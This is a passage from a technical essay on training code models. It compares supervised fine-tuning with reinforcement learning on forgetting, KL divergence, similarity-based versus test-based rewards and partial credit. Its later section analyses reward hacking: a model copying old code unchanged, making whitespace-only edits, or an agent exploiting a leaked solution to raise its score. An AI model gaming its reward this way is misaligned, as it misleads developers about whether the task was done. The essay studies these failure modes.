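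Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while hardly changing the old scores, whereas SFT lowered the old scores as accuracy on the new task rose. The drop was steepest in mathematics. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started from higher scores but still could not reach high accuracy without losing old abilities.

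### Training on the model's own samples

Both groups attribute the difference to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning uses text generated by the current policy, called "on-policy" data, while supervised fine-tuning usually uses text from another source.

The argument uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\log P(x) - \log Q(x)\big]$$

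The KL divergence between two distributions, *P* and *Q*, is zero if they are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value. SFT minimizes the divergence with the target distribution as *P* and the policy as *Q*, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes it with the two swapped. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the practical difference is which distribution the samples come from. SFT averages over the target's outputs, so the loss is large wherever the policy gives a target output low probability, and training has to raise that probability. Reinforcement learning averages over outputs the policy already produces.

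The NumPy example shows the effect. Suppose the untrained model writes the removed function `np.product` 80% of the time, `np.prod` 10%, the equally correct `np.multiply.reduce` 5%, and other broken code 5%. Tests would accept 15% of its answers. One way to get a policy that always succeeds is to discard the failures and rescale the rest, which gives `np.prod` a probability of 2/3 and `np.multiply.reduce` 1/3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other policy that always succeeds is closer to the original, if one measures distance by the KL divergence with the new policy as *P*. The distance is the negative logarithm of the original success rate:

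$$-\ln(0.10 + 0.05) = 1.90$$

SFT on the reference `np.prod` instead trains the model toward a policy that always writes `np.prod`, at a distance of −ln 0.10, or 2.30. If the reference used `np.multiply.reduce`, the distance would be 3.00. SFT has to move the model further when the model would rarely write the reference.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always succeed. They call this preference for the closest policy RL's razor. They acknowledge that one assumption, about which distributions the model can represent, does not generally hold for neural networks, and they offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency rather than a guarantee.

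The theorem is much less helpful for a similarity reward. It relies on many answers earning full reward, so that training can choose the one nearest to the original model. Under edit similarity, only the reference text earns full reward. A policy that maximized this reward would write `np.prod` every time, which is also the target of SFT, and its code would be just as far from the original model's. The KL penalty of 0.001 in the GRPO runs of Wu and colleagues is far too weak to change that. The policy is free to vary only the reasoning it writes before the code, because the reward ignores that reasoning.

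So the retention in ReCode and SWE-RL needs a somewhat different explanation. The most likely one is that training never got close to the optimum. Each update only changes the relative probabilities of programs the policy already writes, and real patches are so varied that the policy rarely reproduces one, as the exact-match run in SWE-RL showed. If so, retention should get worse if training continues until the policy reproduces its references. Wu and colleagues report HumanEval+ scores only for their finished models, so their results can't confirm or rule this out.

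The experimental evidence for the role of on-policy data is stronger than the theory. Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the policy's own samples and makes bad samples less likely, and either difference could matter. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of the two.

| Method | Whose samples? | Uses wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | current policy | yes | low |
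| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | current policy | no | low |
| SimPO | other models | yes | high |
| SFT | other models | no | high |

SimPO trains a model to prefer one given answer over another. Forgetting varied with the source of the samples, not with whether training used wrong answers. The second method in the table amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers if the model generates new answers at every step.

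### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues claim more broadly that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task. If they are right, a developer can estimate forgetting during training without testing the model's earlier abilities.

They first tested it on a small image classifier, because they could train one that small to convergence hundreds of times. The new task was to label a handwritten digit as odd or even by giving any digit of the same kind, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all fully correct. The old task was to recognize items of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. Changes in the weights accounted for at most 58%.

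Shenfeld and colleagues also used this setting to test whether reinforcement learning itself protects against forgetting. They calculated which correct labels would change the network least and used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's results. The outputs a model learns therefore seem to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

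The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is looser for language models. In the original experiments with Qwen, the curve accounted for 71% of the variation. Chen and colleagues checked the claim on their two smallest models and found a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Some of their cases contradict the claim. For example, after training on MMLU, one Qwen model had diverged by 3.0 and lost 14.0 points elsewhere, while another version had diverged by 9.2 and lost only 11.9. In all six of their comparisons, though, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss. KL divergence seems to separate the two families of methods well, but it is a poor predictor of which of two SFT runs will forget more.

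There is also no agreed explanation for why a shift in a model's behavior on new prompts should damage its behavior on unrelated ones. Shenfeld and colleagues list this as an open question.

### The KL penalty and the advantage

In ReCode, DAPO retained about as much general coding ability as GRPO, even though it has no KL penalty. It solved one HumanEval+ problem fewer than GRPO on Qwen2.5-Coder and two more on DeepSeek-Coder. This suggests that the KL penalty isn't the reason reinforcement learning retained more than supervised fine-tuning, but the evidence is weak because the penalty in the GRPO runs was already so small that removing it changed little.

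Chen and colleagues ran a better test of the KL penalty. They trained models using GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.05, 50 times larger than in ReCode, and then without the penalty. Gains and losses were similar, except that Llama models trained on IFEval retained less without it. Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models without a KL penalty, and these still lost very little of their earlier ability. The penalty may help in some cases, but it isn't the main reason that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting.

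Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they attributed the difference to how the algorithm computes advantages. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which multiplies each update by the raw reward rather than by an advantage. They conclude that REINFORCE learns more slowly than GRPO but causes similarly little forgetting.

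Their figures support this for MMLU and Countdown, where neither algorithm caused any real loss, but less well for IFEval. On IFEval, REINFORCE gave Llama about the same gain as GRPO (17.8 and 18.4 points) but more than twice the loss (7.7 and 3.4 points). Qwen gained only a third as much with REINFORCE as with GRPO, and still lost 2.9 points, compared with 0.2 with GRPO. Llama lost 27.8 points under SFT, so the source of the samples still explains most of the difference, but the advantage calculation seems to contribute something.

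### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, is a popular summary of the difference. One of their tests is a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, which a model should handle if it has learned arithmetic but not if it has memorized solutions. Models that went through SFT and then reinforcement learning did much better under the new rule than models trained only with SFT.

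Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reproduced this result but argue that the slogan is too simple. They saved checkpoints throughout SFT and tested each one under the new rule. Llama's performance peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined, and Qwen's peaked at checkpoint 120 of 800. At its peak, each SFT model outperformed the final model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The earlier comparison had used only the last SFT checkpoint, after most of the decline had occurred.

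In their account, reinforcement learning restores ability weakened by too much SFT, but doesn't take the model beyond its earlier best. It also works only from a suitable starting point, which for Llama was between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. Outside that range, the samples were too uniformly wrong or right to provide useful feedback.

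The decline was hard to notice during training because the usual signs of overfitting never appeared. Under the old rule, loss on test problems kept falling and accuracy kept rising. The same could have happened in ReCode, where an earlier SFT checkpoint might have kept more of the model's general ability, but Wu and colleagues do not mention looking for one.

In the card game, SFT first taught the skill and later weakened it, so an early checkpoint could be better than both the untrained model and the final one. But Qwen2.5-Coder already had the skills that HumanEval+ tests, so stopping early could at best have preserved them. Stopping early can also mean learning less. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate for SFT by a factor of ten, the model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after five times as many epochs.

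Jin and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning helps in this game because most hands have several correct formulas. SFT treats every formula except the one in the data as a mistake, while a rule that evaluates the formula accepts any correct one. This advantage carries over to code if the reward comes from tests. A similarity reward shares some of SFT's weakness because it gives a correct program less credit for differing from the reference solution.

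### Whether SFT had a fair chance

SFT and reinforcement learning usually differ in more than the algorithm, and some of those differences could account for part of the gap.

In ReCode, SFT may have taught the models to reply with code alone. That could lower their HumanEval+ scores because they no longer reason first, even if they can still solve the problems. But missing reasoning can't fully explain forgetting in general, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that models still forgot after SFT on mathematics and chemistry data with full reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

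Some of the forgetting measured in these experiments is probably a change of habit rather than a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on Countdown puzzles lowered Llama 8B's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of ordinary conversation from 41.6% to 0.0%. After GRPO on the same puzzles, it was 42.0%. A model that had lost some of its ability would still win occasionally, so the score of zero suggests that the model was answering everything as if it were a puzzle.

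Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can change more than the layout of a model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the models represent unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs internally, using a scale where 1 means that the relations between the paragraphs are the same as in the original model. The reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both had reached similar accuracy on the new task. The lower score doesn't show that the SFT model had lost its knowledge.

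The learning rate may also make the comparison unfair. Wu and colleagues give a single rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, and do not say whether they tuned it separately for SFT. SFT pushes up the probability of every target token at every step, whereas positive and negative advantages partly cancel in GRPO, so the same rate can move the model much further under SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues searched SFT rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, and no setting matched reinforcement learning. A better rate is therefore unlikely to remove the difference, although it might well have reduced the 23-problem loss in ReCode.

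Adapters probably matter less. Wu and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which tends to limit both learning and forgetting. If they also did this for SFT, the large loss occurred despite that protection. If they trained all the weights for SFT, the comparison was unfair to SFT. Wei and colleagues do not report using adapters for either of their models, and their gap on HumanEval+ was 6.7 points, about half the gap for Qwen2.5-Coder.

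In the most informative variation, Chen and colleagues had each model write its own SFT data by answering every training prompt five times and keeping the correct answers. This did not prevent losses on other tasks. After training on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on them, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO.

This result is hard to reconcile with the theory. Correct answers sampled from the original model are exactly what the closest successful policy would produce, so SFT on them should cause little forgetting. It probably causes more because the model trains repeatedly on at most five answers per prompt, and so learns those particular texts instead of the whole range of correct answers it could have produced. The model also changes during training, so the stored answers become less typical of its output.

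Having the model regularly generate new training answers fixes most of this. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models do so at the start of every epoch, SFT was at least about as accurate on the new task as SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on text collected during a GRPO run also came close to GRPO itself. A developer who can select good samples can therefore get much of the benefit without running reinforcement learning. These experiments selected samples by checking the answer. Code without tests would need a filter such as a similarity threshold, which none of the experiments tried.

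The source of the data may also explain why SFT did less damage in SWE-RL than in ReCode. GPT-4 wrote the target code in ReCode. In SWE-RL, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the reasoning and edits it was later trained on, and Wei and colleagues removed the samples that failed their checks. The training text was therefore closer to the model's own style, although the prompt included the correct patch, so the text wasn't identical to what the model would write unaided. The general data in the mixture must have helped too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

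Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, compared SFT and GRPO by training gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to write well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. Both methods used the same small adapters. SFT trained on 367 of the model's own correct programs, while GRPO used a reward based on running the code, with partial credit for programs that ran but gave the wrong output. They then tested the model on 152 problems about algorithms that were not in the training data.

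SFT raised the pass rate from 90.1% to 94.1%, slightly more than GRPO, which raised it to 92.1%. The difference between the methods is three problems. In C++, SFT gained 9.5 points and GRPO lost 9.5, but each language had only about 21 problems, so each change amounts to two problems. When Maveli and colleagues repeated the SFT run with three other random splits of the algorithms, the average gain was 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7.

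These results give no evidence that GRPO generalizes better than SFT when both start from the same model's output and use the same adapters. However, the results cover only new problems of the kind the model trained on. Maveli and colleagues did not test whether either version had become worse at other programming tasks.

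## Where similarity misjudges correct and incorrect code

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they behave the same on every relevant input, even if their text differs. An ideal reward would give equivalent programs the same score and worse-behaving programs a lower one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, cites Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so every practical reward is an approximation.

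Text similarity is a rough one. In the `return a + b` example, it rated correct programs too low and a wrong one too high, and both errors also occur in more ordinary code. This function counts the readings that lie within a permitted range, including both limits:

```python
def count_in_range(xs, lo, hi):
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if lo <= x <= hi:
            n += 1
    return n
```

A common mistake is to write `<` instead of the second `<=`, which excludes readings equal to the upper limit. The table compares this bug with two correct versions. One renames the counter from `n` to `total`, and the other replaces the whole body with `return sum(lo <= x <= hi for x in xs)`.

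| Version | Correct? | Edit similarity | ES* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | yes | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| `<` instead of the second `<=` | no | 0.99 | 1.97 |
| Counter renamed | yes | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| One line with `sum` | yes | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Introducing the bug takes one edit, while renaming the counter takes 15 because the name occurs three times. Swapping two independent assignments would also lower the score without changing what the program does. A comparison that first gave all variables standard names would stop penalizing the renamed counter, but it would still rank the buggy version above the one-line version.

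### The case for similarity as a proxy

The argument for using similarity as a reward assumes that the reference is correct, that most good solutions resemble it, and that as a program's text gets closer to the reference, its behavior does too.

References are usually but not always correct. Wei and colleagues used patches that a project's maintainers had merged, and presumably reviewed. They removed pull requests that were made by bots or only updated version numbers, but accepted some noise to keep as many good examples as possible. A merged patch can also include changes unrelated to the bug, so a model that fixes only the bug gets a lower similarity score. ReCode's `np.cross` pair passed a human check even though the new code gives a different result.

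A correct reference can also contain details that the model had no way to infer. The Qwen Team, which also builds training tasks from pull requests, notes that the real requirements may depend on offline discussions, a project's conventions or its maintainers' expectations, any of which may be missing from the task description.

Correct solutions tend to resemble the reference less when a task can be solved in more ways. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models write Java programs for 115 problems in which several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) work together. They compared each program with a reference using the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU, and the correct programs had a median score of only 0.536.

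Real bug fixes also vary widely, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for SWE-RL. Because the reward compares text instead of meaning, it may keep the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well.

Having several references helps. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, compares each program with every available reference and keeps the highest CodeBLEU score. If the counting task had a second reference that used `sum`, the one-line version would score 1.00. But a merged pull request provides only one reference, so most of the data that makes similarity rewards attractive can't be scored this way.

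The third premise, that closer text means closer behavior, is plausible for large differences. A program that shares 90% of its text with the reference is more likely to work than one that shares 10%. But among programs that share more than 90%, the remaining differences may be harmless or may break the program, and the score doesn't separate the two cases. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) describes this problem in models that revise code after a reviewer's comment. The real revisions change only a few tokens, so a model that makes a different small change still scores well. In earlier work by Tufano, which the paper discusses, median CodeBLEU scores averaged above 80%.

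### Library updates and open-ended problems

The argument for similarity rewards is strongest for updating library calls. The reference is short and easy to check, and correct answers look alike because nearly all the code should stay the same. A correct program therefore rarely gets a very low similarity score.

For the same reason, a wrong program nearly always gets a high score, as `my_ufunc.doc` did. GRPO partly corrects for this by comparing rollouts within each group, but the reward still doesn't distinguish harmless differences from serious ones in the few lines where the rollouts differ.

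Similarity rewards are least suited to open-ended problems. The description leaves the choice of algorithm to the programmer, so a low score is weak evidence that a program is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues trained on such problems with a similarity reward and got mixed results.

*Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) gives some idea of how much the task matters. The researchers checked whether 100 programs that ChatGPT had translated from C# to Java, and 100 that it had written from English descriptions, were functionally equivalent to their references. They found that 59 of the translations were equivalent, compared with 31 of the programs written from descriptions, and they blame the descriptions' loose wording. The gap partly reflects how hard each task was for the model, so it doesn't directly measure how well similarity works.

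### How well similarity tracks correctness

Reported correlations between similarity and quality range from below 0.2 to above 0.99. Much of this spread comes from whether researchers correlated scores for individual programs or averages over many programs.

The highest correlations between similarity scores and human ratings come from averages. *CodeBLEU* (2020), which introduced the measure of the same name, scored several systems on three tasks and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.98.

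*VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models complete code for a particular version of a library. The models filled in a missing token, line or block of several lines, and the paper compared several text measures with test results. Each correlation in the table is based on 12 pairs of averages, one for each combination of three models and four kinds of prompt. The pass rates and match rates are for GPT-4o, with the import statements and the library version in the prompt.

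| Missing code | Passed tests (%) | "Exact match" (%) | Correlation with tests: exact match | Correlation with tests: prefix match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 71.2 | 76.3 | 0.9995 | not used |
| Line | 51.8 | 79.0 | 0.981 | 0.820 |
| Block | 22.6 | 59.2 | 0.897 | 0.655 |

The ReCode paper cites the declining correlation for exact match to support adding a syntax check to string matching. This is weaker support than it seems, because "exact match" in *VersiCode* only means that the output uses the right library function. That test becomes too lenient as the code gets longer, since more can go wrong around the call. GPT-4o's blocks used the right function 59% of the time but passed the tests only 23%. ReCode's own exact-match reward compares the whole text, so it instead becomes too strict as the code gets longer.

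The prefix-match column is more relevant to similarity rewards because prefix match compares the text itself. Its correlation with the tests also falls. The correlation falls less for Critical Diff Check, which *VersiCode* proposes, from 0.992 for lines to 0.963 for blocks. This measure checks the syntax and details of the library call, such as the number of arguments and keyword argument names. The averages suggest that checking the few details that matter works better than comparing all the text.

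A measure whose average correlates well with correctness across models may still work poorly as a reward, because GRPO has to rank several programs that the same model wrote for the same prompt. Across the 23 models tested by Huang and colleagues, the number of problems solved on the first attempt and the average CodeBLEU score have a correlation of about 0.72, calculated from their table. Yet the scores of individual correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and some incorrect programs scored higher than correct ones. Even the averages could mislead, since Mistral 7B averaged 0.50 but solved only 3 of the 115 problems, while WizardCoder 33B averaged 0.46 and solved 48.

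*CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports much lower correlations between CodeBLEU and passing the HumanEval tests, from 0.175 to 0.496 depending on the programming language and which of two rank correlations is used. The paper proposes a learned measure that compares internal representations of the two programs instead of their text, and finds that it does better on average. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) disputes the learned measure's value as a substitute for tests, finding that it correlated only weakly with passing them and more strongly with edit similarity. This suggests that the measure still mostly picks up similar wording.

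Similarity might look better if the goal is to help a programmer, who can repair a nearly correct program. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022) tested this by comparing BLEU, edit similarity and test results with programmers' ratings of HumanEval solutions for accuracy, usefulness and the effort needed to correct them. According to the summary in *David vs. Goliath* (2025), edit similarity matched all three ratings better than BLEU did, and test results matched them better still. Combining test results with edit similarity gave the best match, so similarity added some information that the tests missed.

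Length can also distort similarity scores. In *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for filling gaps in code, the smallest Qwen model had a high edit similarity for its pass rate because a line limit cut off the worst endings of its outputs. The short, tidy beginnings that remained scored well even when the library call was wrong.

### Whether training narrows the range of solutions

Edit similarity gives full marks only to code that matches the reference exactly, so training on it could teach a model to abandon other kinds of solution. There is little evidence on whether this happens.

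The closest experiment is in *KASER*, where Duan, Fernandez and Lan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to predict the code that a particular student would write, including the mistakes. They used supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO with a reward that summed three scores: CodeBLEU similarity to the student's real code, overlap with the student's errors, and a bonus for differing from the other rollouts in the group. To measure variety, they calculated the average distance between the programs that each model wrote for the same problem.

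| Training | Java data | Python data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.082 | 0.279 |
| GRPO without the variety bonus | 0.079 | 0.260 |
| GRPO without similarity | 0.081 | 0.275 |
| GRPO with all three scores | 0.088 | 0.298 |

Without the bonus, the programs were less varied than the SFT model's. The drop was clear on the Python data, but on the Java data it was smaller than the variation between runs. The similarity score doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Duan and colleagues removed it and kept the bonus, the programs were less varied than with all three scores. The task is also unusual because each problem has many references, one from each student. Training with a single reference per problem could narrow the output more.

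Loss of variety is also a concern when the reward comes from tests. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) adds a penalty for near-duplicate programs to a test-based reward, to discourage repeated solutions within a group of samples. For most developers, the number of problems a model can solve in several attempts matters more than the variety of its text. In ReCode, pass@5 rose after training with a similarity reward, which makes a severe loss of useful variety unlikely there.

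### Errors made by tests

Tests measure behavior, so they give all the correct versions of the counting function the same score. Wrong code can still pass, however. If no test includes a reading equal to the upper limit, the version with `<` passes them all.

Even a sophisticated checker accepts some wrong programs. Huang and colleagues checked the Java programs with Java PathFinder, a tool that tries the different orders in which threads can run, up to a limit, and looks for faults such as threads that wait for each other forever. They inspected 115 of the 829 programs that passed by hand and found that nine were wrong. Four of these passed the wrong values, and two had threads that never interacted as the task required. In one example, each thread created its own copy of an object they were supposed to share, so the threads could not interfere with each other and the tool found no fault.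 Ordinary tests would have a different error rate, because the tool checks how threads interact and not what the program outputs.

Tests that are too narrow reject correct code. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests required a function name that was not in the description. The Qwen Team found similar flaws in tasks built automatically from pull requests. Some descriptions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required the program to reproduce a typo in its output.

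To find such tasks, the team built an AI judge that explores the project, reads the tests and decides whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. Tasks that a model had never solved were much more likely to be flawed, so some apparently hard tasks are badly specified or badly tested. Removing the flagged tasks before reinforcement learning improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Compared with human labels, the judge's best F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) was about 95 out of 100 for clarity but only 81 for whether the tests match the description.

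Tests are still easier to correct than a similarity score. One more test, with a reading at the upper limit, catches the `<` bug in every program that contains it. More references raise the scores of correct programs that resemble them, but the buggy program keeps its similarity of 0.99 to the original reference.

### Partial credit for passing some of the tests

Partial credit can be based on similarity or on the share of tests passed. The share of tests passed seems safer because it depends on what the program does. A May 2026 study by Li, Liu and colleagues compared it with an all-or-nothing reward.

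Three models were trained on 3,521 programming problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, with 16 rollouts per problem and 768 updates. All other settings were the same for both rewards. The table shows the percentage of 403 test problems that each model solved.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
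| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit did not reliably improve pass@1. Pass@16 was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower with partial credit, or roughly seven to nine problems. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but pass@16 was lower in all four rows. With GRPO, the first model also learned to solve almost the same training problems under both rewards, with different outcomes on only 97 of the 3,521.

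Li and colleagues tried two refinements on the same model. Giving harder tests more weight produced a pass@1 of 40.4%. Using partial credit for the first third of training and the all-or-nothing reward for the rest produced 40.6%, the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

On the 392 tasks where no program in the group passed every test, partial credit hardly changed the probability of a correct solution, even though it should help most there. When the researchers added a reworded version of that solution to the group, the update clearly raised the correct solution's probability under both rewards. In many groups from the 20 tasks they examined more closely, some programs' individual updates made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so the effects tended to cancel.

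In one reported case, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One program multiplies all the numbers together and then divides by each in turn. It passes 84% of the tests before the product becomes so large that the program runs out of time. Another program is closer to a workable method but contains a logical error and passes fewer tests. The training update therefore reinforces the division method and discourages the program that needs only a small repair.

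Li and colleagues counted such cases using DeepSeek-R1's sorting of the failed programs into "helpful" ones, which needed only a small fix, and "harmful" ones, which used a different core algorithm, were too slow, or relied on tricks that suited the particular tests. Both classes appeared in 318 of the 392 tasks. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. This kind of misranking is why the update favored a harmful program over a helpful one in the 225 tasks mentioned earlier.

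These counts probably overstate the problem somewhat. In the other 202 mixed tasks, the best helpful program did at least as well as the best harmful one, so the pass rate was right more often than not. The labels also depend on a comparison with only one correct solution per task, so a program that uses a different algorithm counts as harmful even if it is one line away from working. The probability measurements have a similar limitation, because an update could make another correct solution more likely without affecting the one the researchers tracked.

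Partial credit helps only if programs with higher scores are closer to a full solution. Rescaling the scores doesn't fix a wrong ranking. *RefineRL* (2026), for example, squares the share of tests passed before the first failure, so passing only the first half earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. This makes a complete solution worth more relative to a partial one, but a poor method that passes more tests still scores higher than a good method with a bug. The Nemotron-Cascade rule that counts similarities below 0.5 as 0 has the same limitation, because it doesn't change the order of the higher scores.

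Similarity might do better than the pass rate at picking out the programs that Li and colleagues call helpful, because a program that follows the reference's method but contains one mistake usually shares much of the reference's text. In the grid example, similarity would probably give the repairable program the higher score if the reference also avoided division. Similarity is at a disadvantage once the model starts to succeed. A program that passes every test always gets the highest pass rate in its group, so the pass rate's misleading partial scores matter less as training goes on. But a similarity reward can keep ranking a near-copy with a bug above a correct program that looks different, however good the model becomes.

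## How a model can raise the score without doing the task

A similarity reward can overrate a wrong program even when the reward isn't used for training. Reward hacking begins when training makes the model produce more of the outputs that the reward overrates, so the score rises but the model gets no better at the intended task. The model doesn't need to plan this, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for their score.

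A single output often can't show whether a model is hacking the reward. Suppose a model should update a library call but returns the old code. It may have overlooked the update note, in which case the rule has scored a mistake too highly. It is reward hacking if the model returns old code more and more often during training because old code scores well.

*The Verification Horizon* defines reward hacking slightly differently for coding agents rewarded for passing tests. It attributes ordinary false passes to gaps in the tests and reserves "reward hacking" for cases where the agent actively exploits information it was not supposed to use, such as a leaked solution. The resulting patch may be correct, in which case only the record of how the agent produced it reveals the problem.

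### Returning the input unchanged

ReCode, the library-update project, is exposed to a very simple hack, because the prompt contains the old code and the target usually differs from it by only a few characters. One of the updates that Wu and colleagues discuss concerns `torch.gels`, a PyTorch function for least-squares problems, which version 1.2 deprecated in favor of `torch.lstsq`. Suppose the old line is `x = torch.gels(b, a)` and the target is `x = torch.lstsq(b, a)`. Turning one into the other takes four edits, and the longer line has 21 characters, so a model that returns the old line gets

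$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{4}{21} = 0.81, \qquad \text{ES}^* = 3.5 \times \frac{17}{21} - 1.5 = 1.33$$

out of a possible 2. For valid code that is *d* edits away from the target, where the longer text has *L* characters, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{ES}^* = 2 - 3.5\,\frac{d}{L}$$

The reward for copying therefore rises with the amount of unchanged code around the call.

| Text compared | Characters | Similarity of the unchanged copy | ES* |
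|---|---|---|---|
| The line alone | 21 | 0.81 | 1.33 |
| With `import torch` above it | 34 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| A longer snippet | 100 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| A short script | 300 | 0.99 | 1.95 |

The syntax check doesn't help, since the old code is valid Python.

Copying is also safe. If a model migrates the line perfectly with probability *s* and breaks the syntax otherwise, its average reward is 4*s* − 2. This beats the 1.33 for copying only if *s* is above 0.83. In the 100-character snippet, *s* would have to be above 0.96. This is an extreme case, because most failed migrations would still be valid code and would lose less reward.

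### What group comparison corrects

Under GRPO, a high score for copying does no harm if the group also contains a better answer, as in the NumPy task. In a group of seven copies and one exact migration, the migration gets an advantage of +2.65 and each copy gets −0.38, regardless of the snippet's length. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the migration's advantage would fall from 0.58 for the single line to 0.12 for the 100-character snippet.

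The correction requires the policy to sample a migration. If the policy migrates the call in 5% of its attempts, 66% of groups of eight contain no migration. If all eight attempts are copies, the update does nothing to discourage copying, and if a few are broken and the rest are copies, the update reinforces copying.

To score higher than the old code, a migration must also be closer to the reference. A model could write `x = torch.lstsq(input=b, A=a)`, which calls the new function correctly but names its arguments. This line is eight edits from the target and scores 1.03, less than the unchanged line. In a group with seven copies of the old line, it would get an advantage of −2.65 and each copy would get +0.38, so the update would train the model to keep the old call.

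Reducing partial credit doesn't change this ranking. *NES* (2025), which trains small models to suggest a programmer's next edit, gives full reward only for an exact match. Any other suggestion earns half its edit similarity if that similarity is above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Under that rule, the untouched line would earn 0.40 and the version with named arguments would earn 0.36.

Wu and colleagues don't report how often their models returned the old code, before or after training. A rising reward would not show this, because a policy that always copied would already score well. Widespread copying is unlikely, though, because the trained models got better at the CodeUpdateArena tasks, which supply no old solution to copy. The untrained Qwen model solved 67% of those tasks, which suggests that correct migrations were common enough during training for the group comparison to work. Counting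 the outputs that match the old code would measure copying directly and take almost no effort.

### Scoring only the change

If the reward compared patches instead of finished code, an unchanged copy would get the lowest score for valid code. Its patch is empty, so its similarity to any real patch is 0, which the ES* formula would turn into −1.5. The correct line with named arguments would then score higher than the copy.

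Subtracting the old code's similarity from every score has no effect under GRPO. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *PEGRL* for a similar task, in which a model translates a text and then revises its own draft. All the revisions in a group start from the same draft, so subtracting the draft's score lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. Shen and colleagues instead give a revision zero if it is identical to the draft and the draft's estimated quality is below 0.95.

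A check for identical text misses copies with trivial differences. *AVIATOR* (2025) describes a system that adds known types of security flaw to C and C++ functions to create training data for flaw detectors. One version uses GRPO and a CodeBLEU reward to train the model that makes the edits. Early prototypes sometimes changed only the whitespace, so the finished system treats an edit that changes only spacing or comments as a failure and tries again. The paper doesn't attribute these edits to the reward, and an untrained model can produce them too.

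A reward for small edits can make the problem worse. *CROCODIL* (2026) includes a term that penalizes a model for changing more than the original developer did:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha D_m / D_h}, \qquad D = (\text{characters changed} + 1)(\text{lines changed} + 1)$$

*D_m* is the size of the model's edit, *D_h* is the size of the developer's, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 1 and the developer changed 40 characters on two lines. A model that makes an edit of the same size scores 0.5, while one that changes nothing scores 0.99. The term therefore makes sense only alongside a reward that requires the edit to work. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) combines edit distance with test execution and gives failed repairs a reward of −0.2, so a model is penalized for leaving a bug in place.

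### Deleted code and redundant calls

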